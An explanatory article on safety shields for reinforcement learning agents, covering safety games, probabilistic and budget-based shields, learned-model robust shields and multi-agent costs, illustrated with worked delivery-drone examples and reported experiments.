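# Safety Shields for Reinforcement Learning Agents Among Other Agents in Uncertain Environments

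## What is a shield, and what does it do for a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a shield checks an agent's actions at run time and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, and an error by a drone or a car can cause a collision. A shield lets the agent keep learning this way while preventing the worst errors, and it stays in place after training, once the agent is deployed. How well it protects depends on what its designers know about the world, especially about the other agents in it, such as pilots, drivers and pedestrians, whose next moves the designers do not control.

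### Reinforcement learning and its models

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the task policy is the one the agent learns in order to earn reward, before any safety correction. Early in training the agent has little evidence about which actions earn reward, so it has to try some whose outcome it cannot predict, which is called exploration. Exploitation is choosing whatever has worked best so far, and a learning agent needs some of each.

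The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, defines it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

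$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the model can leave out the history. Someone who knows $P$ can compute the best policy, though the computation is sometimes very large. A reinforcement learning agent does not know $P$ and has to learn by acting.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone to show why learning by trial and error is dangerous. The drone flies in a wind from the southwest over a grid where some cells contain buildings. In one cell beside a building, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability $p$. With probability $1-p$, the wind carries it northeast into the wall. An agent that learns only from its own flights can estimate $p$ only by repeatedly flying north from that cell,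 and some of those flights end in the wall.

When another drone is in the air, the natural model is a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. Several agents choose actions, and the next state is a random draw that depends on all of those actions. Each agent has its own reward and, in the standard formulation set out in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), maximises its own expected discounted return. The other drone can instead be included in the transition function of an ordinary MDP, which Könighofer and colleagues allow for in their basic model. This works as long as the other drone responds to each state with fixed probabilities, but unlike the wind, another pilot may well change their behaviour when the first drone finds a new route.

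### Putting a price on crashing

A reward penalty for crashing cannot protect the drone while it learns, because the agent has to crash to receive the penalty. The penalty can also fail after learning has finished.

Suppose the drone receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and $-1$ for a crash, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Flying through a gap between two buildings gets it to the customer in 10 steps, but one flight in twenty ends in a crash at the far end. A detour takes 30 steps and carries no risk. The expected return is $0.99^{10} \times (0.95 - 0.05) \approx 0.81$ for the gap and $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$ for the detour, so even an agent that learns the optimal policy takes the gap and crashes on 5% of its flights. A crash penalty above roughly 2.6 would make the detour the better choice, but the designer can't calculate that threshold without the crash probability, which the agent is supposed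 to learn.

Experiments show the same behaviour. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. The unshielded agent still learned the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, despite a penalty for crashing. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for the lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), an unshielded simulated car learned to drive around a block. It was still hitting walls when the experiment ended, although every crash brought a penalty and a restart.

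Penalties sometimes teach an agent to act safely without a shield. When Könighofer and colleagues added another drone to the grid, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid it and received about as much reward as the shielded agent. However, the unshielded agent had collisions while it was learning, and the shielded agent had none.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process takes safety out of the reward. It adds a cost function $C$, for instance 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else, a discount factor $\gamma_c$ for costs, and a limit $d$:

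$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call constraints of this kind the most popular way to model safe reinforcement learning. Such constraints are appealing because the designer only has to state how much harm is tolerable, rather than guess how many deliveries a crash is worth.

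However, the limit applies to an average. With $d = 0.01$ and no discounting of costs, a policy that crashes on one flight in a hundred satisfies it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that has to stay below a maximum temperature, where the constraint limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not prohibit any individual violation. Goodall and colleagues point out that discounting weakens the constraint further, because later violations count for less. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a crash at step 200 counts for only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so a drone that is certain to crash at that step still satisfies a limit of 0.15.

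Setting $d$ to zero fixes both problems in theory, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically never occurs. It does not help during training, when the agent does not yet know which policies satisfy the limit. One common family of algorithms subtracts $\lambda$ times the excess cost from the reward, raising $\lambda$ when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. The penalty for a crash therefore rises only after crashes have happened. Goodall and colleagues report that such methods often break the constraint heavily during training, as the updates swing back and forth across the limit. Other algorithms for the same problem do better but require more computation and more assumptions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also describes significant violations during training, particularly when an agent explores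 new states or actions, and seeks algorithms that bound these violations.

### Blocking the action itself

A shield checks each action the agent chooses against a safety analysis before the agent executes it. If the analysis doesn't allow the action, the shield blocks it, however much reward the agent expected from it.

A shield has to act before a crash becomes unavoidable, so checking only whether the next state is a crash is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A shield therefore needs two sets of states. The failure set contains the states that count as a violation, such as a collision. The safe set contains the states from which the agent can still avoid the failure set under the stated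 assumptions. The shield permits an action only if it keeps the agent inside the safe set or, where outcomes are random, keeps the risk of failure below a chosen threshold.

A shield may have to block an action because of what could happen seconds later, as with the hot-water tank in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. The tank holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds between switches. If it opens the valve at 94 litres and nobody draws water, 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close, filling the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

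Below that level, the learner can look for the way to keep the water hot with the least energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody has written down how, and the shield contains no information about it. A shield forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety, a property Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. This property distinguishes a shield from a very cautious controller, which could keep the tank half full forever and learn nothing.

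### Before the choice or after it

A shield acts either before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues called preemptive, removes the unsafe actions from the list, and the agent picks from the rest. A post-shield, which they called post-posed, checks the agent's choice before it reaches the environment. It lets a safe action pass and replaces an unsafe one, for example with a command to brake. The rule that supplies the replacement is called the fallback policy.

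The pre-shield requires the learning algorithm to accept a list of permitted actions, called an action mask, that changes from one step to the next. Integration is simple with several popular algorithms that have versions accepting a mask, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, but can be hard with algorithms that don't. The advantage of a pre-shield is that the agent still makes the final choice among the safe actions.

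A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. The agent need not be aware of it. However, the designer must decide how to assign rewards when the shield replaces an action. Suppose the agent proposed "north", the shield flew the drone west, and a reward arrived. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the drone carried out. For the rejected proposal, Alshiekh and colleagues considered either a penalty or the same reward that the replacement earned. The choice affects what the agent learns, but under both rules the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. This gives the agent back some of the control it would have had with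 a pre-shield.

Listing actions works for a drone on a grid, which has finitely many moves. An agent that sets a motor's thrust has infinitely many, so a post-shield can instead replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is called projection. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that a projected action lies on the border of the safe region, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe, and suggests choosing an action some margin inside it.

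Neither position helps when no safe action is left. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement where possible. Pranger and Könighofer's software falls back on the least risky actions available, which is sensible, but the guaranteed threshold no longer holds in that state.

### From circuits and aircraft to learning agents

Shields were first developed for hardware, in *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), to enforce a few critical rules on circuit designs too complex to verify in full. The paper's example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without an interval when both are red. The controller itself can be complex, with sensors, pedestrian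 buttons and adjustments for the weather. The shield monitors its inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break a rule. Earlier methods of run-time enforcement don't suit a traffic light, because they halted a program at a violation or delayed its actions until they were shown to be harmless, and a traffic light can neither halt nor wait.

Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the circuit with a learning agent, and their shield needs a model of the environment. The traffic-light shield can do without a model of the traffic because its rules concern the lights, which it can set directly. The rule for a drone concerns where the drone ends up, which depends on the wind as well as the drone's actions. The model their shield uses is an abstraction, a simplified version that covers everything the real environment might do. They call the need for it the method's main downside, but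 argue that it is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state.

Control engineers were building much the same thing under names such as run time assurance and safety filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of nearly nine g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. In the terms used for learning agents, Auto GCAS was a post-shield and the pilot was in the place of the task policy. Safety filters usually deal with continuous motion and draw on different mathematics from the circuit tradition. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists reachability analysis and control barrier functions among the main families. Reachability analysis computes the states that a system can be driven into,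 and control barrier functions limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set.

### What the designer has to supply

Every shield needs a definition of failure, a model of what can happen, and an assumption about the other agents.

The designer has to define safety in terms that the shield can evaluate. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the object in front of it. The shield also does not protect against harms that the designer left out of the definition.

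The model can omit many details, such as the air temperature or the address on the parcel, as long as it keeps everything relevant to safety. The strength of the shield's guarantee depends on the model's quality. According to Goodall and colleagues, exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics supports a hard guarantee or an exact probability, and a cautious abstraction supports a worst-case guarantee. A model learned from data supports high confidence at best.

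The assumption about other agents is usually the hardest of the three to check, because they have their own aims and may also be learning. In their demonstration with two drones, Könighofer and colleagues assumed that the other drone was trying to cause a collision. The resulting guarantee holds for every move the model allows that drone. Outside a small grid, this assumption can be too strict. They concede that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly, in which case no action counts as absolutely safe. A milder assumption lets the agent choose from more actions, but the guarantee no longer holds once another agent violates it. Pranger and Könighofer kept the worst-case assumption even for an adversary that only walked a fixed patrol route. Their shield guards against moves the adversary never makes, and it would still hold if the adversary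 left its route.

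## How does a shield judge the risk of an action when outcomes are random?

A shield that has a correct model with finitely many states can work backwards from the failure states to compute how risky an action is before the agent takes it. One version of this calculation ignores probabilities and guards against every possible outcome, while another computes the probability of failure and compares it with a limit. Both need a model known in advance, which an agent in a new environment usually lacks.

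We can work through both by hand on a small grid. Its columns are numbered 1, 2, 3 from west to east, and its rows are lettered A, B, C from south to north. A building occupies cell 4D, and the rest of the grid is open. A drone can steer north or east. It goes where it steers with probability 0.9, and otherwise a gust carries it diagonally to the northeast.

### The worst case as a game

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to turn such a model into a two-player game, called a safety game, by deleting the probabilities. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome which that action can have. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a failure from it whatever the agent does. The algorithm finds the dangerous states as follows:

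1. Start with the failure set, here the single cell 4D.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one outcome inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The first pass adds 3C, because a gust from there ends in the building whether the drone steers north or east. It does not add 3D, because although steering east from there would hit the building, steering north leads to 3E or 4E, both open. The second pass adds 2B, from which a gust leads to 3C, and the third adds 1A. The fourth adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. Its running time grows only linearly with the size of the game.

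The remaining cells form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. In each safe cell, the drone has at least one action that can lead only to safe cells, so a shield that permits only such actions keeps the drone out of the building forever. In 2C, for example, the shield permits north and blocks east, because east can lead to 3C. Reachability analysis applies the same idea to continuous motion.

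The game's weakness is that it treats an unlikely gust the same as a likely one. A drone in 1A that steers sensibly hits the building only if three gusts come in a row, which has a probability of 0.001. The algorithm still puts 1A in the same class as 3C, where a single gust is enough to cause a crash. A drone that has to start from 1A therefore gets no guarantee.

### Probabilities and a threshold

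The probabilistic version replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Let $x_h(s)$ be the smallest probability of failure within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It equals 1 in the failure set for every $h$, and $x_0(s) = 0$ everywhere else. For the other states,

$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a).$$

Here $r_h(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows $a$ if $r_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold the designer sets. The computation grows linearly with the horizon $h$ and with the number of states and actions.

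In 3C, either action has a risk of $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. Steering east from 2C usually leads to 3C, so its risk is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.09$. With a horizon of at least three steps, the cells near the building come out like this:

| Cell | Risk of north | Risk of east | Allowed at ε = 0 | Allowed at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | 0 | 0.9 | north | north |
| 2C | 0 | 0.09 | north | north |
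| 3C | 0.1 | 0.1 | neither | neither |
| 2B | 0.01 | 0.01 | neither | both |
| 1A | 0.001 | 0.001 | neither | both |

At a threshold of 0, the shield makes the same decisions as the safety game. At 0.05, it lets the drone fly through 1A and 2B. But a gust can still carry the drone from 2B to 3C, where no action meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback.

A shield with a short horizon can miss danger that lies beyond it. With $h = 2$, the calculated risk in 1A is 0 because the building is three gusts away. But if an agent runs forever and every step carries some unavoidable risk, it is certain to fail eventually, so a shield with an unlimited horizon would block every action. Another reason for a finite horizon is that errors in the model accumulate over a long one (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*). *Shields for Safe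 Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure takes.

The same recursion can include other agents. If the designer knows how likely each of their moves is, those probabilities go into $P$. If the designer treats another agent as an opponent instead, the recursion takes the maximum over that agent's moves but still averages over random events such as gusts of wind. The model is then a stochastic game, and the software by Pranger and Könighofer computes shields for such games too.

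### Two demonstrations with a delivery drone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates each kind of analysis, both with pre-shields. The shield against the hostile second drone came from a safety game. The shielded agent avoided every collision and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it from the start, so the agent only had to learn the route.

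The other demonstration had wind instead of an opponent, a horizon of 20 steps, and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. At 0, the drone had to fly all the way around a building and ended up with a lower reward. At 0.03 and 0.05, it could still fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of 0.

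Tolerating a little risk clearly helped on this map. Neither demonstration tests a shield whose model is wrong, because the same people built the shields and the simulated world.

### A limit on each step does not limit the total

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so an agent's total risk over many decisions can exceed it. Suppose a drone's route passes ten corners. Cutting a corner carries a 5% risk of a crash, and flying wide of it carries none. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the shield lets the drone cut the first corner because the drone could still fly wide of the other nine. The same calculation allows it to cut every later corner. A drone that cuts all ten crashes with probability $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, eight times the threshold.

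The problem arises because the minimum in the recursion scores an action as if the agent will be as careful as possible afterward, but nothing requires it to be. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety requirement with high probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same type of shield and explains that ignoring past risk keeps the computation tractable.

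Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy. A threshold of 0.5% would keep the total risk of ten actions just under 5%, but the shield would then forbid every cut, even when the drone wants to make only one and that one would have been acceptably safe.

Jansen and colleagues also consider scoring each action as if the agent would make the worst possible choices afterwards. This limits the total risk, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action. At the first of the ten corners, even flying wide would score $1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$, because the drone could still cut the other nine.

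The remaining option is to track the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such schemes, called permissive policies, as conservative and hard to compute. It adds that they restrict an agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. This objection is fair for any single flight, but a limit on the crash rate over whole flights has to count the risks that turned out well.

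### Guaranteeing the overall probability

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a risk budget $q$ to the state. The budget is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur from that point on, and it starts at the limit $p$ for the whole task. With each action, the agent also declares a new budget $q'(s')$ for every state that could come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

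$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the smallest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$ with no time limit, so it equals 1 in the failure set. The new budgets may not exceed the old one on average, and no budget may be lower than the risk the agent can't avoid.

The drone reaches the first of the ten corners with a risk budget of $p = 0.10$. Cutting the corner causes a crash with probability 0.05, and a crash uses a budget of 1, so the budget $q'$ left after a successful cut must satisfy $0.05 + 0.95\,q' \le 0.10$. This makes $q'$ at most about 0.053. After a second successful cut, about 0.003 is left, which is too little for a third. A drone that cuts two corners crashes with probability $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, just under the limit of 0.10, and it can learn which two corners are worth the risk.

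Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent restricted in this way fails with probability at most $p$, even before it has learned anything. They also prove that, if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit. In practice, the shield needs an upper bound on $\beta$. The usual recursion approaches $\beta$ from below, so stopping it early would underestimate the danger. They therefore use an algorithm that computes an upper bound as well as a lower one.

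They tested the method in several simulated environments, the largest a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The agent stayed within its limit throughout training and outperformed two established algorithms for constrained learning. It generally learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, and the budgets enlarge the set of states and actions it has to explore. The limit applies to each episode separately, so a long training run can still include crashes. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a related method that doesn't need a known model, but its bound depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of cost.

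A budget requires an agent that declares its plans. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) studied what a shield can guarantee when it must work with any policy and observes only the choices the policy makes along the way. Ideally, the shield would keep every policy's total failure probability at or below a limit $\nu$ and never interfere with a policy that already meets the limit. The safety game achieves both for $\nu = 0$. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can achieve both.

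To prove this, suppose chance sends a drone to an eastern or a western district, each with probability one half. In either district, the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the east meets this limit, as does one that takes it only in the west, but a policy that takes it in both districts always crashes.

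Now the drone arrives in the east and chooses the shortcut. Whether the shield should allow this depends on what the drone would have done in the west, which the shield cannot observe. Blocking the shortcut in both districts interferes with policies that meet the limit, but allowing it in both permits some policies under which the drone always crashes. The risk budget avoids this problem because the agent has to divide it between the two districts before one is chosen at random.

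Heck and colleagues then study shields with weaker guarantees. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it does not guarantee that the limit is met. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths, which guarantees that the limit is met, but it was overly conservative in their experiments.

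Their most useful construction lies between these extremes. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, it computes the worst total risk that could result from allowing it, and permits it only if that total stays within $\nu$. In the example, the shield would allow the shortcut in whichever district came first in the log and block it in the other. The order of the log matters because a useless exception early on can use up the allowed risk and prevent the shield from permitting a later one.

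The same procedure can run while the agent is operating, but only if the shield is updated between episodes. Heck and colleagues show that updating it during an episode can let unsafe policies through. For example, the shield could then let a drone take the shortcut in whichever district it happened to reach.

On a drone-delivery model with 1,859 states and a limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. A shield that permitted only the safest actions prevented every crash but allowed 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built from a log allowed 66% of them, with a crash probability of 0.20. The shield built during operation allowed 54%, with a crash probability of 0.16. A conventional threshold shield allowed every choice and left the crash probability at 0.24.

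The guarantee requires memory, time and data. On the drone model, the shield built during operation used about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with less than 2 for the simplest shield, and answered about 700 queries per second instead of 2,700. In most of the tests, a shield built from a log needed about 40,000 construction steps to become nearly as permissive as it ever became, and it needed more with the reckless drone. These requirements are modest for a small model, but the designer must also know every transition probability, which is harder.

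### Analysing only the states just ahead

All of these shields need values for many states, most of which the agent will never visit. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute the values during operation instead. Their method suits agents that do not have to decide at every step. A service robot in a factory, for instance, chooses a corridor at a crossing and then has nothing to decide until the next crossing. The shield analyses the next decision while the robot travels.

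The other robots keep moving while this one is on its way, so the shield cannot predict the exact state on arrival. It builds a small model that starts from the present positions and covers every combination of moves the others could make before the robot arrives, with the probability of each. The model continues for $h$ more turns from each possible arrival state. For each corridor the robot could take next, the shield computes the minimal probability of a collision, averaged over the arrival states. If another robot commits to a corridor early, the shield can drop the possibilities this rules out and recalculate.

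Könighofer and colleagues use a relative threshold taken from the shield by Jansen and colleagues. If the safest option has risk $r^*$, the shield allows an option with risk $r$ when $\delta r \le r^*$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a safest option at 2%, the shield allows any option with a risk of up to 4%. The safest option is always allowed, so the robot always has a permitted action. However, the threshold sets no absolute limit on risk, so the shield lets the robot take the safest corridor even if it has a 40% risk of a collision.

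They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first and loses if it runs into the other. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, all 200 computations they timed for each setting took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. Making the snakes longer hardly affected the computation time, even though it greatly increases the number of possible positions in the game as a whole.

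With a horizon of 15, the shielded learner never lost a training game to a collision. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for the unshielded learner. A slow calculation only delays a game, but a robot may reach the crossing before the analysis has finished, so it needs a safe way to stop there.

### What each additional agent costs

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the model by Jansen and colleagues, a state consists of the position of every agent and whose turn it is. With $|V|$ possible positions and $m$ other agents, there are $|V|^{m+1}(m+1)$ states. For 100 positions, that is 20,000 states with one other agent and 50 billion with four. Even an algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states is therefore little help when there are many agents.

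Jansen and colleagues simplified the problem for a Pac-Man game, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They left out the dots that the player collects, which affect the score but not safety, and this cut one maze from roughly $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. They also limited the horizon to ten steps and ignored ghosts too far away to reach the player in that time. They computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. For two ghosts with risks $r_1$ and $r_2$, the combined risk is $r_1 + r_2 - r_1 r_2$ if the dangers are independent.

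Even so, the computation took about 10 minutes for one ghost in a small maze and five and a half hours for four ghosts in a large one, on a single processor core. Part of that increase comes from the larger maze. The shield also helped less with more ghosts. During training, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts, the agent won no games either way, although its average score was still much higher with the shield.

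Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses against three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately can also understate the risk, because the best escape from one ghost may lead towards another.

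## Can a shield protect an agent that has to learn the environment's probabilities?

A shield can protect such an agent only if the shield's designers know something about the environment before learning starts. The shield needs a model to judge which actions are risky, the model needs data, and the data come from exploration that the shield should already be restricting. Letting the agent explore freely first and computing the shield afterwards leaves the agent unprotected when it knows least. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* that nobody can ensure safety in general without initial information about how a robot moves. The methods for this problem differ mainly in the kind of information they start from.

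### Intervals in place of single estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) samples outcomes from a simulator for every state and action, and uses them to compute intervals that contain the transition probabilities with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

The grid from the previous section shows why relying on a point estimate, or single best guess, is dangerous. A gust occurs with probability 0.1, and in cell 3C it blows the drone into the building. Suppose the designer doesn't know this probability and estimates it by simulating 20 flights from 3C. About one time in eight, none of the 20 flights meets a gust. The estimate is then zero, and a shield that used it would let the drone fly through 3C freely. With no gusts in 20 flights, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval,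 a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 0 to 0.168. This interval contains the true value, and a shield that uses its upper bound treats 3C as dangerous.

More samples make the shield less cautious. From cell 2B, the drone crashes only if two gusts come in a row, so the true risk is 0.01. If 100 simulated flights from each of the two cells produce 10 gusts per cell, both intervals for the gust probability run from 0.049 to 0.176, and the worst-case risk in 2B is $0.176^2 \approx 0.031$. No shield can then be built for a drone that starts in 2B with a risk limit of 0.02. With 1,000 flights and 100 gusts per cell, the upper end falls to 0.120 and the worst-case risk to about 0.014, so a shield exists. In a full model, all the intervals have to hold at once. To be 95% sure that 1,000 intervals do, the designer has to give each one at most a 0.00005 chance of missing the true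 probability, which makes the intervals wider.

The shield gives the agent a risk budget, as in the method for known probabilities, but the budgets must now add up even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if every true probability lies in its interval, every policy the shield permits breaks the safety rule with probability at most $p$, the designer's limit. This holds from the first training step. Because the intervals are estimated from a finite number of samples, the overall guarantee holds with the chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments.

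The theorem requires that the safety-relevant part of the environment have finitely many states and that the worst-case risk at the start not exceed $p$. It also requires the designer to know which outcomes are possible, because an interval cannot rule out an outcome that never appeared in the sample. Alternatively, the designer can know a minimum probability that holds for every possible outcome. For instance, if every possible outcome has a probability of at least 5%, 72 simulated flights that all go north are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the action has no other outcome.

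In the experiments, the designers also needed a simulator that could sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The shield then learns about risk from crashes in simulation, and it protects the real agent from the start. The theorem does not cover a simulator whose probabilities differ from those of the real environment.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built on point estimates frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents often earned high rewards. The interval shields met it whenever the program could construct one. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to exist. With more data, the rewards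 approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The safety measurements use only 15 evaluation episodes per configuration and three random seeds, so the proof is much stronger evidence for the interval shields than the measurements.

The worst case may change from step to step, so the guarantee also covers another agent whose behaviour varies, provided its probabilities stay inside the intervals. But as the sample grows, the intervals narrow around the average behaviour in it. If a driver later starts to behave differently, the new behaviour is more likely to fall outside the intervals if they were learned from a larger sample of the old behaviour. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave an extension to stochastic games for future work.

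### Updating the shield during learning

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) studies an agent without such a simulator. The agent can only run episodes from the usual starting state, so it can learn about a dangerous action only by taking it. The designers need to know which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely each outcome is.

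The agent counts outcomes as it learns. After every 1,000 episodes, the program turns the counts into new probability intervals and recomputes the shield. An action passes if, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, some choice of later actions keeps the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. When no action passes, the shield allows actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. At first the agent has no data and almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly applies this second rule, which offers little protection.

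A cautious shield can also stop the learning it depends on. Suppose the data place an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. The shield blocks the action, so the agent never tries it, the interval never narrows, and the action stays blocked even if its true risk is 10%. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best probabilities in the intervals, would allow the action until the data showed that its risk was above 20%. By default, the researchers keep the cautious shield but ignore it on a random 5% of training steps, when the agent picks from all actions and may therefore take unsafe ones.

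They ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the final policy was unsafe with the default settings.

| Environment | States | Danger | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | another plane that changes altitude at random | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | a stationary predator towards which the agent can slip | 4.5% |
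| Sinkholes | 400 | holes, on ground where the agent can slip | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | a profitable road with a small risk at each of 100 steps | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | a gravity well that can drag the agent in | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes at the crossroads and 99.2% near the gravity well, despite a strong penalty for violations. In most environments, the agent committed about as many violations during training with the adaptive shield as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. Some environments required a long horizon. At the crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and the final policy was unsafe exactly as often as without a shield.

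The researchers compared three ways of estimating the model. One produced point estimates, and another produced intervals with a statistical guarantee, similar to those in robust shielding. The third, which they used by default, updates its intervals faster but gives no guarantee. The guaranteed intervals sometimes stayed too wide for the cautious shield to find actions below the 5% limit. With point estimates, the agent in the antlion environment almost never left the area around its starting position. This may be because the estimator begins by treating all outcomes of an action as equally likely, which makes a slip towards the predator look common.

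Caution about the estimates did not always produce a safer policy. In the aircraft environment, the agent soon found an imperfect route and flew it often. The intervals along that route narrowed, which made it look safer than routes the agent had hardly tried. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route might have existed. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 8.3% to 12.9%.

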